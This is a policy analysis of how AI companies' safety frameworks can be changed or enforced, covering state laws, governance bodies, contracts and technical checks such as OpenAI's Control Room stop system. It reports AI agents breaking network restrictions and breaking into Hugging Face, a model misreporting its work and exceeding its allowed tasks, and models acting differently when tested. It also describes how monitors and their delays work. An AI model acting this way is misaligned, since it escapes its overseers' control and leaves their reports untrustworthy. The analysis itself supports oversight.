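*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's framework in this way. It borrows a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour, which distinguishes between what an object demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows. For example, a speed bump discourages speeding, and a locked gate refuses entry.

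They first compared the framework with 24 categories of risk in a catalogue of the research literature. By their coding, the framework demands evaluation in none of the 24. It requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three, and only allows OpenAI to evaluate the risk in the other 18. They then coded the powers of the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. The framework only requests advice from the group and oversight from the board, and it refuses the group the power to block the chief executive.

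The title's claim that the framework guarantees nothing depends partly on how Coggins and colleagues define a demand. They count something as demanded only if nobody can work around it, a test no written policy could pass, and they point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". The count of 18 categories also sounds worse than it is, because it includes environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, which a framework about catastrophes was never meant to cover. The analysis of who may overrule whom is more useful, because it shows that OpenAI can proceed against its own experts' advice without violating the framework.

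Someone has to judge whether a model is dangerous, and tests go out of date, so removing every discretionary word wouldn't solve the problem. Firm wording also didn't stop xAI from releasing its coding model. But it let anyone who read the two documents see within minutes that the company had departed from its rule, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex never reached a conclusion.

### When OpenAI held back

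OpenAI's behaviour later in 2026 is evidence that a company will not always find a reading of its commitment that lets it carry on. After the July break-in, Johnston and Calvin told Nolan that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used in July might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not say directly whether the models had reached the threshold.

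On 7 August, thirteen days after Nolan's article, OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical capabilities. The two-week training pause and the hold on its largest run followed both events, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Other measures are easier to trace. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI responded to the break-in by stopping its most advanced models from working on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume.

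The rating itself led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. After 7 August, it extended its new monitoring beyond training and evaluation to everything Astra did with tools, and applied its strictest security controls to Astra and other cyber-related work. The monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

The best evidence that the framework made a difference is OpenAI's treatment of Astra. Astra was not the model that had broken into Hugging Face, yet it came under the tightest restrictions, and OpenAI cited its Critical rating as the reason. The company also insisted that its measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Still, nobody knows whether OpenAI would have accepted such tight restrictions, or even rated Astra so cautiously, if the break-in hadn't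 happened a few weeks earlier.

In the framework, OpenAI also made a milder promise than the halt, which was to add safeguards during development for a model that it only forecasts will become Critical. The August controls fit that description. OpenAI announced only that Astra "may" have reached the threshold, which kept it closer to the milder promise than to the halt.

A second pause, in September, had no obvious connection to a threshold. An agent had got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped the training run involved and temporarily halted similar work on its most capable systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

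At the end of that month, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI withheld the model even though it was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult work.

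The company treated this decision as separate from the September pause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short of the company's bar for safety and alignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Neither explanation refers to a threshold in the framework. An agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back whatever its framework required.

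OpenAI cancelled only the public release. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Most of the incidents with its agents had happened during internal evaluations, and the misalignment safeguards disputed in February were meant to cover large-scale internal use.

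## Making written commitments harder to change through law, boards and contracts

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This allowed the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, as well as its own promises, when it alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards. A developer that ignores its framework now risks a penalty, but it can usually avoid one by rewriting the framework first.

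### The duty to follow a framework and the freedom to rewrite it

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its own models.

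A company therefore can't delete its whole section on thresholds, but SB 53 doesn't limit how high the company sets them. The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". Zhu's test for a material change applies to single commitments, whereas SB 53 refers to a modification of the framework. A company that edited one footnote, as Anthropic did in May 2025, could argue that it didn't have to publish a justification.

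Suppose a company has promised not to release a model before finishing a particular test, and the test isn't done by 28 February, the day before the planned release. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks SB 53. If it first posts a new framework that drops the test, it can release the model on 1 March as planned and has until 30 March to publish its reasons. Either way, the public gets the model on the same day without the test having been finished. SB 53 sets no standard for the company's reasons, and nobody outside the company can refuse the change.

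The law still makes it harder for a large developer to drop a safety limit without telling the public. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, and left the limit in its framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that did the same would risk a penalty unless it publicly changed the limit.

SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about following its framework, about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. The ban would cover statements about risk in a system card, a voluntary policy or a changelog. A company that described a weakened safeguard as a clarification might be breaking this rule, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

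Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Gallagher argues that a penalty this small does little to deter a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. A court ruling that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

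The attorney general also needs evidence, which the whistleblower rules may help provide. Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules matter most for commitments such as securing model weights, where a breach may leave no public trace.

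### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats almost word for word California's duties to follow the framework and justify changes to it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The official version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date.

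Unlike California, New York has an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The office may consider extra publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use that power to require a complete list of changes with every revision, without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois followed in July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the same 30-day rule for revisions, plus a yearly independent audit.

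According to Zhu, developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every twelve months, include with each update a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Following the Code is one way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers and restrict their access to the market under that Act, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

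| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties enforceable from | 1 Jan 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2028 | 2 Aug 2026 |
| After a material change | New text and justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog with the update; AI Office receives it within five business days |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
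| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must an outsider approve a weaker text first? | No | No | No | No |

The EU's penalties are on a different scale, and its regulator, the AI Office, sees more than the public does. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the framework it maintains for the Code, so the public can't compare successive full versions as the AI Office can.

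### Whether Washington will override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required a company to supply a model without a safeguard promised in its framework, SB 53 might no longer require the company to keep that promise. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to end a contract unless Anthropic relaxed its safeguards, which shows that a federal customer may want such terms.

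So far the federal government has tried to override state AI laws without passing a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are void where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power. But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against the original.

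Congress could settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and which would set federal duties for the largest developers. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has been rewriting it since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't yet agreed to it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so this narrower override now looks more likely. California's duties still applied in early December 2026.

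### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and designates it there as the company's framework under California law.

The two OpenAI documents define the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but only the voluntary Preparedness Framework contains the promise to halt development. In the legal document, which it wrote for California, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development". OpenAI could remove the explicit halt from the Preparedness Framework without changing the legal document, though a reader might infer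 from the quoted wording that work on an unacceptable model has to stop.

Someone who wanted to enforce the halt could still argue that SB 53 covers the Preparedness Framework, because it fits the law's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The ban on misleading statements also applies to both documents. But a court might well let the company choose which document the law enforces. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on the Preparedness Framework, would be harder to bring now.

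Gallagher calls Anthropic's arrangement a dual-track system, in which the detailed commitments aren't legally binding and the binding ones are vague. Gallagher says Anthropic defined risk tiers in its compliance framework without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic has revised the framework since Gallagher wrote this in spring 2026 and has withdrawn the earlier versions, so readers can't check how far the criticism still holds.

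OpenAI says it has two documents because they do different jobs. It describes the governance framework as applying the relevant parts of its voluntary approach to specific legal duties. The legal definitions also depend on computing power, and OpenAI doesn't want its own policy to depend on that. This is fair, since a model trained with less computing power could still be dangerous.

There is also a good argument that OpenAI doesn't make: a company penalized for every missed goal would publish fewer and easier goals. That justifies keeping research targets out of the legal document, because a company can try hard and still miss them. But it is a poor reason to leave out a promise to halt, which a company can always keep if it is willing to accept the consequences.

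Legal requirements have strengthened some commitments. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal document covers "harmful manipulation", using an approach the company calls exploratory. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into the document it wrote to satisfy the law, although Zhu's method counts the move as a weakening.

### Boards, trustees and the power to refuse

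A company's directors are best placed to refuse a change before it happens. At Anthropic, a majority of directors could keep a promise in place by voting against a revision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no veto, so it would depend on the directors it elects to vote that way. If any of them voted for the revision, the Trust would normally have to wait for a vacancy or an election to replace them.

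As Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but it also means that investors could remove the Trust's check on the company if enough of them agreed.

OpenAI has divided responsibility for its two documents. The legal department oversees updates to the governance framework, and the company presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. The framework describes this step as "for oversight" and does not state that either body can reject the updates. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons for them.

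The committee has a stronger power over releases. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it can require safeguards, including halting a release. The committee could therefore stop a dangerous model even after management had removed the rule against releasing it. But without that rule to block releases by default, the committee would have to step in each time.

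A company that wanted a firmer limit could write it into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document of an American corporation. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, directors generally can't amend the certificate without a stockholder vote. A clause in it could require the trustees' consent before the board weakened specified commitments. Management and the board then couldn't release the company from those commitments themselves. Stockholders still could, and they have money at stake if a commitment delays a product.

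### Contracts and liability for misleading statements

A contract is the usual way to make a promise that neither party can change alone. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer to maintain the safeguards in a named version of its safety framework, give 60 days' notice of any reduction, and refund the bank if it cancelled because of the reduction. The contract needs to name the version because, if it refers to the framework "as updated from time to time", the bank has agreed in advance to every later revision.

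Even a well-drafted contract protects the public only incidentally. A customer such as a bank can waive a safety clause in return for a discount, and people who would suffer in a catastrophe usually can't sue over a contract they didn't sign. Customers also tend to focus on the product they use, so few would negotiate over what a developer does with an unreleased model. Audits may make safety clauses easier to write. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the new audits and disclosures will change vendor contracts and how buyers vet suppliers.

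Investors could ask for similar terms, such as a right to approve any weakening of the framework, or to demand early repayment of a loan if the company weakens it. They have more influence than most customers, but also more to gain from releasing a model early. A lender worried about lawsuits might insist on such terms, while a shareholder hoping for growth might ask the company to drop them.

Liability for misleading statements doesn't require the person who relied on a statement to have negotiated it. Investors in a listed company, for example, can sue over statements in its prospectus, but only if those statements were false or misleading when the company made them. A developer that sincerely promises to pause and openly changes its mind two years later may have betrayed its employees' trust without having misled anyone in the legal sense. These rules apply more readily to a company that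 claims to follow a commitment it has already abandoned.

A court can also impose a limit of its own. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails, as thezvi describes. Only a court could have lifted such an order, so OpenAI could not have escaped it by editing a policy. Thezvi wasn't sure the case had merit and noted that some commentators doubted it on free-speech grounds. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

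### Proposals for a stronger limit

The easiest proposal to implement is a duty to list every material change. Zhu argues that existing laws require the wrong thing, because a justification explains why a framework changed but may not identify what changed. Under Zhu's proposal, a developer would list each altered commitment and state whether it had become stronger or weaker, in a form readers could check against the text. Developers' own accounts clearly identify only about a third of material changes, so this would be a large improvement for little work. It would help employees, directors and regulators notice changes they might object to, though it wouldn't give anyone the power to block them.

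Outside auditors would address a different problem, whether the company does what it wrote. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor each year who has expertise in frontier models and no financial conflict. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. California nearly did something similar. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 with yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law has none. (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit, but the amended text of the RAISE Act doesn't contain that duty either.)

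A federal draft from June 2026 went further than Illinois. It would have required licensed auditors to check compliance every six months and given them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could therefore have cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California if a court treated it as one violation.

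TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is reasonable because the frameworks use phrases like "sufficiently minimize", although developers could fix much of the problem by writing clearer commitments. Gallagher's more serious objection is that an auditor who checks a company against a weak framework will probably find that it complied. Zhu adds that an auditor who reads only the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. The auditor should therefore also receive the previous version and report which commitments the company has removed.

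Some AI companies have agreed to audits that no statute requires. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A public promise to the president may be awkward to break, especially for a company that wants government contracts. But the accord is voluntary, and the administration that negotiated it could agree to relax it.

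Gallagher's answer to weak frameworks is to have someone other than the companies write the standards. In American accounting, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the rules that auditors check companies against. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the freedom SB 53 leaves to developers is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic's trouble with outdated biological tests supports Ball's view on testing methods, but it argues less strongly against fixing a few outcomes, such as which thieves a company must be able to keep out.

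Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi. If its rules bound all three, none could use the other two as a reason to loosen a commitment. Competition was the central reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge. Much would depend on the voting rules. If each member could veto weaker standards, a company that wanted one would need the other two to agree. If the members could relax a standard together, the body might only help them weaken their commitments at the same time, since all three have already made some of their caution depend on what rivals do. A developer outside the group could also put pressure on all three.

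Antitrust law complicates this, because competitors who agree to delay products may be restricting competition. Thezvi argues that the problem disappears when companies make the agreement in response to a law or a lawsuit. That favours the accounting model, in which a public regulator supervises the private body, over one that the companies run themselves.

The last proposal is to require notice before a weaker commitment takes effect. SB 53 lets companies justify a change up to 30 days after making it, when the model may already be on sale. If the law instead required 60 days' notice for any weakening and kept the old text in force until then, the company that removed its unfinished test on 28 February could not lawfully rely on the new text until 29 April. Releasing the model on 1 March would break its own framework, and it could face a penalty.

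Stronger commitments could take effect immediately, but a revision that weakened any part of a commitment would have to wait 60 days, even if it strengthened another part. The waiting period would need an exception for rules that turned out to be dangerous to follow, and someone outside the company would have to approve any use of the exception. The delay would give people time to object, but a developer willing to wait could still make the change.

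## Turning a written commitment into a technical check inside the company

Legal limits work mainly through penalties, which come after a developer has broken its commitment and perhaps after the model has gone on sale. A technical check acts earlier, because the software won't carry out a release that doesn't meet the required condition. Someone at the company then has to meet the condition or change the rule.

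Few commitments in safety frameworks are ready to be turned into technical checks, because companies wrote them for people, who can fill in gaps that software can't. Converting a commitment means deciding which action to block, what condition the action must meet, what counts as evidence, where to place the check, what happens when something fails, and who can change any of these choices.

### Six choices for one sentence

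xAI's former limit on dishonesty is about as easy to convert as these commitments get. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the condition for deploying a model was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI repeated the limit that December in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and replaced it in June 2026.

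The check needs to block deployment. A company can deploy a model by putting it in its own app, selling access to businesses or handing it to a cloud provider, and a check on only one of these would miss the others. A better check blocks a step they all share, such as copying the finished model to any server outside the research cluster. A computer also has to carry out that step, since software can't block a decision that people make in a meeting.

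This rule is convenient because its condition is a comparison between two numbers. The word "maintaining" complicates it a little. xAI uses a system prompt, a standing instruction, to tell its models not to deceive the user. If the company has to maintain the rate, the check should run again whenever the model or that prompt changes.

The check needs evidence in the form of a test score that belongs to the right model. A hash, the fingerprint Zhu used to tell apart two files with the same label, can also identify a model's weights. If the testing system stores the hash with each score and digitally signs the record, nobody can attach last month's score to this month's model by mistake.

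The check belongs in infrastructure that every release has to pass through. If each team adds it to its own release script, one of them will eventually forget it or copy an old version.

When the score is missing or the testing system is down, the check can either block the release, which engineers call failing closed, or allow it. Blocking is the natural choice for a new model because it only delays the release. It is less obviously right when a company wants to replace a faulty model with the previous one, because if nobody had saved the older model's score, the check would keep the faulty one in use.

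Finally, someone needs the update authority, which is the power to change the limit, the test and the exceptions. Tests go out of date, and in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI expects "significant changes" as its models improve. If the manager in charge of a launch holds this power, the check does little to constrain that manager. The company could give the power to an office with no stake in the launch, require two signatures, make every change wait a week, or go further and share the power with an outsider.

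### The limit in pseudocode

One version of the check looks like this:

```
LIMIT    = 0.50
TEST     = "MASK, version 1"
SETTINGS = ["reasoning on", "reasoning off"]
EXEMPT   = []     # only the update authority can add a model

function may_deploy(model):
    if model.hash in EXEMPT:
        return ALLOW
    for setting in SETTINGS:
        result = find_signed_result(model.hash, TEST, setting)
        if result is missing:
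            return REFUSE
        if result.dishonesty_rate >= LIMIT:
            return REFUSE
    return ALLOW
```

xAI's sentence supplies the limit, the comparison and the name of the test. Whoever writes the code has to supply the rest, and the scores of two real models from 2025 show how much depends on it.

| Model and score | Settings the check requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1: 71.9% | The one xAI reported | Refuse |
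| Grok 4 Fast: 47% with reasoning on, 63% with it off | Both | Refuse |
| Grok 4 Fast: the same scores | Reasoning on | Allow |
| Any model at exactly 50% | Either | Refuse |
| Any model with no stored score | Either | Refuse |

The code lists exempt models instead of covered ones, so a model that nobody thought about still needs a score. This rule would have blocked the disputed release of Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025 until someone with the authority exempted the model. xAI might well have granted the exemption, but a named person would have had to accept the company's argument about coding models before the release.

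The test settings also include the system prompt. A business that builds a product on the model may replace xAI's system prompt with its own, so a score obtained with xAI's prompt may not reflect how the model behaves for that business's customers. The test can change too. In April 2026, when the December framework still specified MASK, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported using "a modified version" of the dataset. The framework allowed xAI to revise its benchmarks, and the modification may have improved the test, but a person still has to decide whether a score on the new version satisfies a rule written for the old one.

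Someone also has to decide how to handle random error in the score. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a score of 47% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be 50%. A cautious check would compare the top of that range with the limit and refuse the model. xAI's sentence doesn't specify whether to use the score itself or the top of the range, and a human reader would probably never notice the omission.

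A hard limit can also distort the score. xAI penalises lying during training, partly in environments designed to provoke it, which should make its models more honest. But if a score decides whether a model ships, the people training it have a reason to make those environments resemble the test, so its score may improve faster than its honesty. The testing team could reduce this problem by withholding some of its questions from them. xAI warns that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

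xAI had a second number that converts in the same way. In the 2025 framework, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The framework also let xAI answer such questions for some "vetted, highly trusted users", including safety auditors. The test therefore has to treat the model's questioner as an ordinary member of the public, or a permitted exception would count as a failure.

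### A clause that software cannot compute

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model it rates High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" includes no number that software could check a model against. Software can confirm that people have completed the paperwork for this decision, but it can't judge whether the risks are low enough.

| Words in the clause | What software can confirm | What people have to decide |
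|---|---|---|
| "reach a High capability threshold" | A signed rating exists for this exact model | Whether the evidence adds up to High |
| "associated risks" | The Safeguards Report has an entry for each risk the framework names | Whether the report misses a danger |
| "sufficiently minimized" | The chief executive or a designee has signed a decision | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| "do not deploy" | No copy leaves the research servers without these records | Whether a trial with a few partners counts as deployment |

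A check on the middle column would still be useful. It would stop a launch when two teams each thought the other had obtained the approval, and it would record who decided. OpenAI would also have to settle questions that the text leaves vague. For example, the designers might want the check to require advice from the Safety Advisory Group, but that would make the code stricter than the framework, which lets the chief executive act without it.

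OpenAI could try to replace "sufficiently" with a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. That would work for some safeguards, but a model that refused 99% of them could still be dangerous if it gave detailed help with a weapon in the remaining 1%. The company said in its April 2025 announcement that it was setting stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Those requirements give reviewers more to examine, but reviewers still have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

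### How OpenAI's Control Room works

OpenAI has deployed a check on something that happens much more often than a release. Its Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, governs every request for model output in the company's research infrastructure, including requests made during training, evaluation and large-scale data processing.

Each job carries an identifier. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, checks this identifier with Control Room before answering a request. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the most detailed press account, one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs.

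The order to stop can come from a researcher or from a monitor, a second AI model that reviews everything the model in training does. The monitor raises an alert when it finds a problem and, if the problem is serious enough, sends the job's identifier to Control Room. Every engine then refuses requests from that job, whichever model it asks for. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own code may keep running, but it gets no more output from any model.

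OpenAI put the check in the inference engines rather than in the code for research jobs, because many different teams write that code and change it often. A safety feature in the job code would work only as well as the least careful team's version. The company uses far fewer versions of the inference engines and manages them centrally. With the check in the engines, a job can't continue after a stop order, even if it contains a bug or is broken altogether.

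This works only if no engine runs without the check. OpenAI has said publicly that it uses AI agents and ordinary programs to continually search its systems for engines where Control Room is missing or switched off, whether by accident or on purpose.

Control Room fails closed, whether the service breaks down or someone tampers with it. According to Diario TI, this already applied to all research jobs on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. As a result, one fault can halt research across the company, which also gives OpenAI a strong incentive to keep the service reliable.

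The 35-second limit comes from a cache. Checking every request with the central service would create too much traffic, so the system stores recent authorisations for a short time, and a job that has just lost its authorisation may keep using a stored one. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the company measures the 35 seconds from the moment Control Room "receives an instruction to stop a job", so the figure excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

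When the agent that got through OpenAI's network restrictions in September 2026 reached an outside chatbot, most of the delay in stopping it came after the monitor's alert. The monitor raised the alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it roughly three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the monitor had sent a stop order to a working Control Room along with its alert, the run would have lost access to the model within 35 seconds. Control Room would not have made the alert come sooner, and it would have let the job continue if the monitor had missed the behaviour.

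### A safety case as the condition for running

OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses AI agents. This turns a judgment into something software can check, namely whether a job has an approved case on file. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces such cases to safety-critical industries. Diario TI reports the requirement but doesn't say whether Control Room itself withholds an identifier from a job that has no case, or whether OpenAI relies on staff to enforce the rule.

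Much then depends on how demanding the safety cases are. OpenAI published its first guidelines on 29 September, and they cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Some of the recommendations would convert well into technical checks. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further work. An urgent alert should pause the run automatically as well as calling a member of staff. Other recommendations, such as reviewing training data by hand, need judgment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

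OpenAI approves its own safety cases. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by its foundation's safety committee, which leaves open how often either happens. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can therefore investigate and report, but nothing in the terms thezvi quotes would let them stop a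 job from running.

### What OpenAI has not published

An engineer assessing Control Room from outside would want to know how often it has stopped a job and how many of those stops were false alarms. CIOL reports that OpenAI has released neither figure. OpenAI also has not released independent measurements of how the system performs under different conditions, or an independent security assessment showing that it covers every research engine. It would also help to know how long a stop order usually takes to reach Control Room after a monitor or a person spots a problem, since that was the source of the delay in September.

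Control Room also covers only research. The company says the systems that serve ChatGPT and its other products are already more centralised and that it can take a model offline quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company doesn't say how long this takes.

OpenAI runs the central service, the engines that consult it, the monitors that send it orders and the process that approves safety cases. It could raise the severity at which a monitor stops a job, or drop the requirement for a safety case, without asking anyone. The press accounts don't specify who inside the company may restart a stopped job or switch off the check, or whether one person could do it alone.

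### Keeping the rules as code

Many software companies already write some of their internal rules in a form that machines can apply. Engineers call this policy-as-code and use it mostly for security. For example, a company might forbid anyone from connecting a customer database to the open internet. The rule is stored in a text file, which a program called a policy engine reads. When someone tries to set up a database, the system that would create it first sends a description of the request to the engine, which approves or rejects it based on the file. Open Policy Agent is a well-known free policy engine.

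With this method, engineers keep the file under version control, which stores every earlier version and records who changed what and when. They can require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. They also write automated tests, and the rows in the table of Grok scores would make good test cases. If someone cut the required settings down to "reasoning on", the test for Grok 4 Fast would fail, because the check would now allow a model that it should refuse. The person making the change would see at once that it affected a real model.

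For a safety framework, this would mean that nobody inside the company could loosen a rule without leaving the equivalent of a redline. But the public would not see it unless the company published the file.

Policy-as-code also creates a new way for a commitment to weaken, because each one now exists in both the published document and the code. A company could raise the limit in the code to 0.60 without changing the document, and someone comparing two versions of the document, as Zhu did, would find nothing. The code and document could also diverge by accident if the policy team published a revision and the engineers never heard about it. As one precaution, the company could store each coded rule with the policy sentence and version it implements, and have the release system block every launch when the version in force has no matching code. Convincing an outsider that the document and code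 match takes more, starting with records that the company can't quietly alter.

### Governance by structure

OpenAI has to search for engines that run without Control Room because its architecture allows such engines to exist. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that this is the wrong way to build a system of rules. McCann, who works for the software vendor Mashin, distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. In most AI systems, different people draw these two boundaries at different times, so they don't match. Some abilities have no rule, which is where accidents happen, and some rules apply to abilities the system doesn't have, which McCann calls theatre. In one example, a company filters an agent's e-mails for credit card numbers that the agent could never obtain, but doesn't filter its web browsing.

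Adding more filters doesn't reliably close the gap, according to McCann, because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, nobody can write a tool that correctly predicts, for every program, whether it will ever send an e-mail. The same limit applies to predicting whether a program will ever break a company's policy.

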